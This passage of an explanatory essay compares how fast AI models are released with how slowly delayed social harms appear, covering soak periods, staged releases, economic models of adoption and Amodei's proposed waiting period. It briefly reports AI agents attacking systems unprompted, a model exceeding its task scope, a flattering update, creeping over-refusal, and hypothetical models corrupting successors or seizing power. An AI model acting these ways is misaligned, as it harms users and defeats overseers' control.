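# AI model release cadence and the latency of societal harms

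## How often models are released and what a soak period is

AI developers release new language models every few weeks or months. Some of the models' effects on people and institutions may take months or years to appear, such as skills fading from lack of practice or firms changing whom they hire. People who study AI policy therefore have to ask whether anyone can observe a model in use for long enough to learn how it affects people before its successor arrives.

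According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 57 days later. Suppose a software firm gave Opus 4.8 to its trainee programmers in the first week, and relying on it slowed their learning in a way that became visible only after six months. The effect would appear around the start of December. By then Opus 5 would be four months old, and the firm might well have moved its trainees to it. Managers would struggle to tell whether the cause was the model the trainees started on, the one they use now, or the habit of using any such model.

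The 57 days are the release interval, the time between one model's release and that of its successor. The six months are the harm latency, the time from a person's or institution's first exposure to a system until the harm occurs. The detection lag is the further time it takes someone to notice the harm, measure it and trace it to its cause. In the example, the managers might blame a weak intake of trainees and realize their mistake only a year later, when they compared notes with another firm.

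Latency also separates acute harms from delayed ones. Acute harms, such as a model deleting a customer's files, happen within minutes or days of use. Delayed harms, such as lost skills or changed hiring, take months or years to develop. The detection lag varies separately from latency. An acute harm, such as a leak of private data on a model's first day, might go unnoticed until the following year.

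A soak period is a set time during which someone watches a released system in real use before the developer expands or replaces it. To reveal a harm, the soak's length S must be at least L + D, where L is the harm latency and D is the detection lag. To fit between two releases, S must be no longer than the release interval R. With L at about 182 days and R at 57 days, no value of S satisfies both conditions, even if D is zero. The developer would have released three successors before the harm occurred, and six before anyone detected it if detection took another six months.

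There are three ways to address this problem, and each has supporters. Developers could lengthen R. One proposal is a waiting period, a required delay before a new model may be used for a stated purpose such as building its successor. Developers could also keep S short, release often and correct faults as they emerge. Or researchers could follow the same people for years, across whichever versions they use, instead of studying a single model. That approach depends largely on carry-over, the degree to which a finding about one model holds for the next.

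### Canary releases and soaks in software

The idea of watching a release before widening it comes from companies that run large online services. Their engineers test new code before release, but a test environment never matches real use exactly, and some faults get through. A canary release limits the damage from those faults. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, defines a canary as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. A small share of users gets the new version, the rest stay on the old one as a control, and the engineers compare the two.

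In an example from Google, a new version of a service fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If the company deploys it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. If the company sends it only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%, and the engineers can detect the fault and undo the change about as quickly as with a full deployment.

The monitoring period is short. Spotify describes a typical hold of a few hours to a day, because at this stage engineers are looking only for obvious trouble such as crashes and slow responses. In *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, Microsoft advises pausing for hours or days, rather than minutes, between one group of users and the next. These "bake times" get longer with each group, so that people in other time zones and with other tasks have time to use the service normally. Amazon's cloud division automates most of this. An article by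 its engineer Clare Liguori, which AWS (2021) submitted to a US standards agency, describes pipelines that deploy changes several times a day and roll them back when they cause trouble, with nobody actively watching most deployments.

Slow faults take longer to detect, and engineers who build products on language models have begun to check for them separately from acute failures. *AI Feature Soak Windows*, a post on an engineer's blog, tianpan.co, recommends one to two weeks of canary for acute failures, then four to eight weeks of observation at full traffic. One of its examples is a model that refuses half a percentage point more requests each week. The weekly change is too small to distinguish from noise, but after eight weeks the product is refusing a noticeable share of legitimate requests. The post gives no data to support these durations, so they are best read as one practitioner's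 rule of thumb. They are also meant for monitoring the product's costs, refusals and answer quality. The firm in the earlier example would learn a good deal about Opus 4.8 from an eight-week soak of this kind, but very little about its own trainees.

Software engineers have also had to choose between observing each release for longer and releasing more often, and they have mostly chosen to release more often. Google tells teams to fit the length of a canary to their pace of development. A team that releases daily cannot run week-long canaries without overlapping them, which Google strongly advises against because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals. Microsoft goes further and prefers frequent small deployments to rare large ones, since problems caused by a small change are easier to fix.

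That arrangement depends on faults showing up within hours and on engineers being able to undo most of them by restoring the old version. Neither condition holds for delayed harms. For example, if a trainee loses six months in which she might have learned to program, restoring the old model does not give her that time back.

Control groups also work for studying slower effects. Google warns against simply comparing a service before and after a change, because something else may have changed at the same time. That risk is greater when effects take months. To avoid it, researchers need a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version or does without the feature throughout the comparison.

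### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI tried a much longer observation period with GPT-2, an early language model that produced fluent text, by releasing it in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Each stage lasted about three months, longer than Opus 4.8 spent as Anthropic's newest Opus model.

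According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, OpenAI did research during those months, both internally and with outside partners. She writes that the time between stages was meant to reduce risk, for instance by monitoring for malicious use and studying potential harms. In May 2019 OpenAI also published text samples from all four sizes, including the two it was still holding back. Outsiders could use the samples to train people and software to recognize machine-written text, and to look for biases in what the model wrote.

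The staged release had a limitation that matters for any soak. At each stage, the public had a smaller model than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. Anyone who watched the 355-million-parameter version for abuse had to assume that the findings would apply to a model four times as large. The research questions were also ones that suited the time available. Researchers can check a body of text for bias within weeks, but they can't use it to detect changes in how readers think or what employers pay for writing.

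The term "staged release" has since become looser. OpenAI gave out GPT-2's weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run the model, and could not take them back. Developers now keep the weights of most of their strongest models private and sell access through their own servers, so they can widen, narrow or withdraw it. A staged release of such a model usually means that the developer first limits access to selected testers, or doesn't allow fine-tuning (further training by customers) until it has dealt with early problems. The term no longer implies releasing a smaller model first or waiting a fixed number of months.

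There is no standard length either. Solaiman writes that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A leak can also cut a stage short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

### The present cadence

The most widely quoted figure for today's pace comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for general ability. In an analysis from July 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each top-scoring model stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

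The seven-week figure measures competition for the top score, so it is an imperfect guide to how long a model lasts. A lead ends when any developer posts a higher score, even if the overtaken model is still its own maker's newest. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. In the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by only 161.29 points to 161.00. When Epoch AI used newer estimates in September, Fable 5 was ahead by 162.48 to 161.71, which would make its release on June 9, 2026, a change of leader.

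The intervals between each developer's releases are more useful for planning a soak, but they depend heavily on which releases one counts. The table shows average intervals calculated from Epoch AI's release dates between August 2025 and mid-August 2026. The last column also includes earlier releases, because new whole-number versions are rare.

| Developer | Successive models in one main line | Any new model or size | One whole version number to the next |
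|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 56 days (GPT-5 to GPT-5.6) | 37 days | 877 days (GPT-4 to GPT-5) |
| Anthropic | 71 days (Opus 4.1 to Opus 5) | 35 days | 428 days (Opus 4 to Opus 5) |
| Google DeepMind | about 80 days (Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash) | 40 days | 342 days (Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 3) |

The time available to study an OpenAI model before its successor arrives averages about five weeks if every release counts, but it was nearly two and a half years for GPT-4 if only whole-number versions count. The intervals also vary widely between models. Google DeepMind replaced Gemini 3.6 Flash after 23 days, while its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, still had no successor in Epoch AI's list by mid-August. At the Chinese developer Moonshot, the gaps between successive Kimi models in 2026 fell from 83 days to 53 and then 34. Epoch AI lists only the models it has scored, so the true intervals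 may be shorter.

Version names don't reliably show what changed. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-4o in 2024, in May, August and November, and Epoch AI scores them separately. A study of "GPT-4o users" that ran through that year could have covered three different models. Google DeepMind also released March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and the May version scored slightly lower.

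Large gains in ability come less often than releases do. Epoch AI lists nearly sixty models from January to mid-August 2026, counting different sizes separately, and four of them set a new high. The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, described the changes at the top since GPT-4 as faster but smaller. Still, the frontier has risen quickly, by 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for the earlier models that did not work through problems step by step before answering. But at that rate it rises little more than two points in two months, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical leading model's score.

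Developers could therefore reserve long soaks for large steps. Suppose a large step is five points, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to score five points above GPT-5, after 126 days. GPT-5.5 Pro added another five points 133 days later, and no model had gained five more by mid-August 2026. The five-point threshold is arbitrary, but it would give a developer about four months per step instead of five to ten weeks per release. That is long enough for the slow faults of a software product to appear, but still too short for the trainees in the opening example.

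Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so the scheme would also miss a minor update that made a model warmer, more flattering or quicker to take over a task without changing its score. For harms that work through habit or attachment, such an update might matter more than a five-point gain in ability.

The release interval also differs from the time a model stays in service, because a new release does not by itself end the use of the old one. A company that has built a product on a particular version may have good reason to stay with it while its developer keeps it running, whereas people who use a chat application often get the new model as soon as the developer makes it the default. Developers cannot set a retirement date for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had a successor within eight weeks, but a firm that downloaded it in April 2026 can run it for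 as long as it likes. Such a firm could give researchers the six months of steady exposure to one model that frequent releases otherwise prevent, but it would be difficult to find. Solaiman notes that downloadable models are hard to track for misuse or harm, and that auditors may struggle to trace an effect back to any specific system.

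## The case for waiting until delayed harms can be seen

The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Some harms are delayed.
2. Some of those harms are irreversible, so withdrawing the model does not repair them.
3. Exposure grows quickly, so a harm that takes six months to appear may by then have reached a large part of the population.
4. The successor arrives before the evidence does.

Developers should therefore lengthen the release interval until it is long enough to reveal such harms.

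The release dates in the previous section support the fourth premise, and surveys give some support to the third. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state and found that over half already used chatbots.

The argument depends most on the second premise. If people could fully undo a harm as soon as it appeared, a developer could release a model at once and withdraw it if something went wrong. The argument also requires comparing the model's harms with its benefits, because waiting delays both.

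### An economic model of waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes that comparison mathematically. In its model, each sector of an economy uses an old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses. The model treats this as a "disaster", a term that covers mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy, as well as physical catastrophes. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage, and some sectors cannot switch back. One of the paper's examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models once they are in use throughout, even after they are clearly harming learning.

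At the start, the probability that a disaster is coming is μ, and if one is coming, it arrives at a yearly rate λ. A sector that has switched will be unable to switch back with probability η. Society learns only as time passes, and μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as no disaster occurs.

A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should switch a sector when the gain from using the new technology now is greater than the expected loss. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

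N − O > μλη × K, where K = O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)

N and O are a sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, G and g are the rates at which those outputs grow, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Damage after a disaster is δ times N. K is the total loss to a sector that gets stuck, which is the output it can no longer get from the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. The product μλη is the yearly chance of getting stuck.

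Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an expected arrival time of 20 years if it is, and even odds that a sector gets stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start out equally good, and the new one improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster. With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years, and under the condition even the least harmful sector should wait about 18 years. The whole delay comes from irreversibility, because if η is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better, which is almost immediately.

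The model also implies that when potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. If the new technology improves 1.8 points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of 40. One reason is that potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes future output more valuable relative to present output, so society loses less from a short delay. In sectors where damage would be small relative to output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

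Private firms switch too early in this model because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. A company's decision to adopt a new AI model is therefore poor evidence that society has waited long enough.

However, the model supports slower adoption, which is different from slower releases. It has no versions or release dates, and the new technology improves continuously. Longer release intervals might slow adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman discuss other tools, including a tax on use and a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and keeps it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. Under such a rule, developers could keep releasing models every few weeks while schools waited to adopt them.

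Delayed harms also fit the model imperfectly. In the model, society notices a disaster immediately and nobody suffers damage before then. The loss of a skill, by contrast, builds up during use before anyone knows to stop, which makes early use riskier than in the model. A quiet period is also less reassuring. If a harm takes a year to appear, six months without any sign of it is almost no evidence that it won't. Even in the model, one year without a disaster lowers the 20% probability only to 19.2%, and 90 days lower it only to 19.8%.

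Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. They call this a simplification and say that early adoption might teach people about misuse, which would justify experiments in a few sectors. In Joshua Gans's model, which is part of the case for releasing often, learning depends on use.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a developer may scale up a technology by each date, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer has privately learned, or how little it cares about harm to others. Going more slowly than the cap allows does no harm, because the developer can still stop if bad news arrives.

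Their model also shows why a small pilot may not be enough. Researchers who watch a large release for a short time and a small release for a long time may still miss a side effect that would appear only in a large release after a long time. Hiring is a plausible example. A few firms could use a model for two years without changing the job market for graduates, and a million firms could use it for a month with no visible effect yet.

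### Amodei's waiting period

The most prominent proposal for a fixed wait comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, though it is mainly aimed at a danger other than delayed harms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

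He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have. This is an argument for learning while waiting, but most of the learning would take place in laboratories. He only briefly mentions a social benefit, which is more time for the public to debate how to use the technology.

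In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei turns the idea into five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on self-improvement, under which a developer that trains a frontier model with significantly greater abilities would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

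Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). The company may extend the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to the same article.

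Neither version of the wait restricts public release. A developer could sell a new model to everyone on the day it finished training, as long as its own researchers did not use that model to build the next one. The wait does not guarantee anyone time to observe how the public uses a model before its successor arrives. As a side effect, it might lengthen the time between releases by slowing work on the successor.

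Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

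Another of Anthropic's measures does affect the public. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats this pause and the six-week delay as one measure, but the six weeks apply to training. The release pause has no fixed length. It ends when the classifiers are good enough, which Anthropic can judge by testing them, without following users over time.

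Amodei's proposals support a soak period for social harms only indirectly. They show that a leading developer will accept some delay and that lawmakers could require it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that safeguards already solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving the economic and social impacts. A longer soak period would have to catch those impacts, but Amodei did not design his waiting period to find them.

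### Critics who want a longer delay

Some critics say the waiting period is too short even for its own purpose. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates its effects with a model built by his organization, the AI Futures Project. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and for the 60-to-90-day estimate he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In his model, postponing one training run by six weeks would delay the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate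 is slightly too low.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same organization's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the best model available to them, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

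These estimates also matter for social harms, because automating white-collar work would itself be a large social change. Postponing it by a few months would give governments and workers more time to prepare, but would not by itself give researchers more time to study each model, since developers could still release several models during those months.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would also pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small.

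The Swedish mathematician Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving toward a canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the November essay, he revised the slower speed to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress occurs during the 14-day waits, which then add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

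Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects the technology to bring great benefits, especially in medicine. He also believes developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason depends on what rivals would do. People who want to wait longer for social harms to appear also have to answer the other two, since waiting would harm patients who need new treatments.

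Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability would also help researchers who study social effects. If they want to follow a group of users for six months, they need to know before they start whether the model will still be current at the end, and they can't know that if the company can end its pause at any time.

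### Slower releases for social and psychological reasons

Lifland and Häggström argue mainly from the danger of losing control of AI. Campaigners who focus on psychological harm have made different demands. In February 2026, Fairplay, a US nonprofit that works to protect children from large technology companies, joined a new research coalition on AI and mental health (Fairplay, 2026). Its stated aims are to document the risks, inform safer design and public policy, and help clinicians recognize and treat AI-related conditions, but they do not include a longer interval between releases.

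The coalition held its first conference in October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called the situation "a public health emergency". According to SmarterArticles, she also said that even the companies building these products do not understand the psychological damage they can cause. Her statement could support the precautionary argument, because it describes a harm spreading faster than knowledge about it, but it could equally support more research or limits on children's use.

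Prinstein's survey shows why longer release intervals might not be the most useful demand. Roughly two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. They formed that preference with chatbots already on the market. Delaying the next model might protect them from a more engaging product, but they would keep using the current one in the meantime. If the current one is harmful, a rule about children's use would reach them sooner.

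## The case for releasing often in order to learn

The case for releasing often starts from the fact that some effects of a model can be studied only once people use it. Prinstein's discovery that some middle schoolers prefer chatbots to other children was possible only because the children already had chatbots. If developers had held their models back until someone understood the effect on friendships, there would have been no effect to study. Supporters also argue that small steps are easier to correct than large ones, and that society adapts to a technology by living with it.

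### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) describes it as releasing AI systems, learning from how people interact with them, and using that evidence to refine safety measures. OpenAI did roughly this with two early models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which it first gave to small groups of testers. It explained at the time that the wider effects of language models on society were still poorly understood.

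OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) sets out this reasoning. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) to arrive in one jump. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. This assumes that much of what developers learn from one system will apply to the next. OpenAI says it also wants to give society time to adapt, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

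OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the older view. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, according to Fortune. GPT-2's staged release in 2019 does look a lot like iterative deployment.

In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out. He wrote that society has to contend with each new level of AI ability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time", but he did not say how much. He also expected periods in which developers would have to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further.

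During the rest of the year, OpenAI increasingly looked for evidence before public release. In July it described failures that its tests had missed but that appeared during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, although the company learned from internal use rather than public release.

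In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. In September it decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short on safety, and *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that it had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

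On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

OpenAI had allowed for such a change in an earlier statement. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would significantly alter its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between upsides and downsides shifted, and it counted social and economic disruption among the downsides. But the dangers behind the pauses of 2026 were cyberattacks and models acting outside their limits, which developers can look for in tests or in a few weeks of closely monitored use. Slow social effects emerge only when people use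 the models in ordinary life.

### Gans's model of learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans put the argument into mathematical form in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Adoption x runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, and values the second period at a fraction β of the first.

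The planner learns only from use. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals x₁, the level of adoption in that period. If no sign of harm appears, the probability of harm falls to:

μ′ = μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + (1 − μ)]

Suppose μ, the probability of harm, is 40%. If half of society adopts AI and no harm appears, the probability drops to 25%. It stays at 40% if nobody adopts AI, however long the planner waits, so delay postpones learning about the harm as well as any harm itself.

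Gans first assumes that society can reverse adoption. The planner can then adopt AI everywhere, see whether it is harmful, and drop it if it is. The expected value of doing so is:

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected benefit minus the expected damage in the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period, which society receives only if AI has proved harmless. The total is positive when μ is below (1 + β)b / (d + βb).

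Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ were below 33%, while one who learns from use should adopt it if μ is below 49%. At 40%, the planner who learns expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.54 in the second, so the expected short-term loss is worth accepting for the information.

If adoption is irreversible, whoever takes up AI in the first period has to keep it in the second. With the same numbers, the planner at 40% should not adopt AI at all. At 30%, a planner who could not learn would adopt it everywhere immediately, but one who can learn should begin with about 59% of society and extend it to the rest if no harm appears. Learning can also speed up irreversible adoption when the planner is mildly pessimistic. At 36%, a planner who could not learn would stay out, while one who can should start with about 44%. (Gans's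 manuscript has algebraic slips in two of its formulas, including a minus sign in the denominator of the condition for reversible adoption, but the direction of his results survives the correction.)

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology. The table compares his first-period results with those for a planner who cannot learn. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more, because b is greater than μd.

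| Source of knowledge | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| Time or laboratory work | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

Gans's strongest result in favor of speed assumes that knowledge comes from adoption and that every sector can switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge comes with time and some sectors may be unable to switch back. Gans's result also requires harm to appear quickly, because full adoption in the model reveals within a single period whether the technology is harmful.

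Gans's assumption that we learn about harms through deployment is the more realistic one for many social harms. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. A laboratory study can measure how a student does with a chatbot for an afternoon, but not what happens once every student has one and teachers have changed their assignments in response. Gans gives the example that AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, yet help them in the longer term by offering new and personal ways to learn.

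He is less confident about reversibility. In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he writes that AI will probably have unintended consequences that are difficult to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. This approach is much more cautious than releasing every new model to the whole public.

### Public use before self-improvement

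In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports Amodei's waiting period but would amend it so that no model may help build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. Developers could still take time before release to make a model honest and build safeguards against misuse. They could also make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals could not use it to speed up their own.

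Patel argues that using a model to build more powerful models is far more dangerous than letting the public use it. If a developer doesn't trust its monitoring to catch a user who wants help with a bioweapon, it shouldn't trust the same monitoring to catch a model that corrupts its successor's training data. He also fears that companies will otherwise keep their best models private to avoid two problems. Public release requires work on safeguards, products and legal questions, which slows research, and each release that threatens more jobs could provoke the government. Patel hopes his rule would alert the public and governments to what AI can do and reduce the concentration of power in the leading company.

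In *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), AdamYedidia, a writer on the forum LessWrong, finds most of this persuasive but doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. The same doubt applies to harms that take longer than 90 days to appear.

*AI Futures* researchers reached a similar view some months earlier in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on a blog from Lifland's organization. The post recommends against delaying public release unless developers also slow down development and their own internal use. The main danger it addresses is a future AI that seizes power. The goals of such an AI would depend on the earlier models that helped to build it, so a check just before public release would come too late. The delay would also widen the gap between the company's models and those the public has seen,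 leaving society less able to understand the technology and respond. The post objects to Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months while using it internally.

The post also acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public models may help rival developers speed up their own research, which its author considers perhaps the biggest drawback of release. A footnote comes close to Patel's rule by proposing that companies publicly release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research, but it sets no minimum period.

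Patel's 90 days would be longer than the average gap between successive models in OpenAI's and Anthropic's main lines. If building the successor took another three months, the public would have six months with the first model, just long enough for the effect on the trainee programmers to appear. But the rule would not guarantee those six months, because a developer could use an older model that had already completed its 90 days to build and release another in the meantime. Researchers would also have to recruit users at the start and follow them, because public use alone does not produce a record of lost skills.

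### Delayed harm and the limits of reversal

Iterative deployment, like a canary release, works best for faults that appear quickly and that developers can undo. In 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days. Gans's own model can show how poorly iterative deployment works for delayed harms.

The periods in Gans's model have no set length. If one period is the 57 days between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, a harm with a latency of six months cannot produce any signal in it, however many people use the AI model. The planner who started at 40% would take on the expected loss of 0.2 and still be at 40%. If a period is a year, the harm has time to appear, but the planner needs only one release and a year of use, and gains nothing from five more releases during that year.

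Gans's argument therefore supports releasing early but offers only weak support for releasing often. If Anthropic had held back Opus 4.8 for six months, the effect on the trainees would have appeared around the end of May 2027 instead of the start of December 2026. Releasing Opus 5 in July did not make the effect appear any sooner. Wider exposure can shorten the detection lag, because a rare harm is easier to notice among a hundred million users than among ten thousand, but it does not shorten the latency.

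The argument from reversibility also relies on an assumption in Gans's model that reversing adoption stops all further damage. But when a company withdraws a model, the trainees do not get their lost months of practice back, and an employer who closed a graduate scheme may not reopen it. In the earlier example, full adoption at 40% had an expected value of 0.34. If a third of the damage continued through the second period after withdrawal, it would reduce that value by an expected 0.36, cancelling the whole gain.

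Gans suggests that governments could invest in social security and education to reduce the damage from lost jobs, and fund alternative kinds of AI so that there is something safer to switch to if the dominant kind proves harmful. These measures make early release less harmful, but they have to be in place before the harm is known.

A better reply from supporters of frequent releases is that a model only slightly different from the last one can do only slightly more harm before someone notices. Large, rare releases would introduce big changes all at once.

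The case for frequent releases is partly right. Suppose that the best models keep improving by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that effects take six months to appear, and that people notice them immediately. With a release every two months, the newest model is always about seven points ahead of the newest one whose six-month effects anyone could know. With one release a year, that gap is 14 points for the first six months after each release and zero for the next six. More frequent releases therefore halve the largest gap, but the average is seven points either way. To reduce the average, developers would have to slow the overall rate of progress, or researchers would have to find earlier signs of harm.

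Small, frequent releases help most when the harm comes from sudden change. A firm that sees AI take over one task at a time has more time to retrain its staff than a firm faced with a model that can suddenly do a whole job. Small releases help much less with harms that come from habit. A trainee who lets AI write her code for six months misses the same practice whether the model improves once or three times in that period.

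## The case for following people and institutions across model versions

Researchers can also follow the trainee programmer and her firm, instead of any one model, while developers keep releasing models at their own pace. Supporters of this approach argue that a delayed harm may not result from any one release. The trainee's habit of asking for code before trying to write it continues across versions, as does her firm's decision to stop giving beginners the simple tasks.

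### Diffusion and release dates

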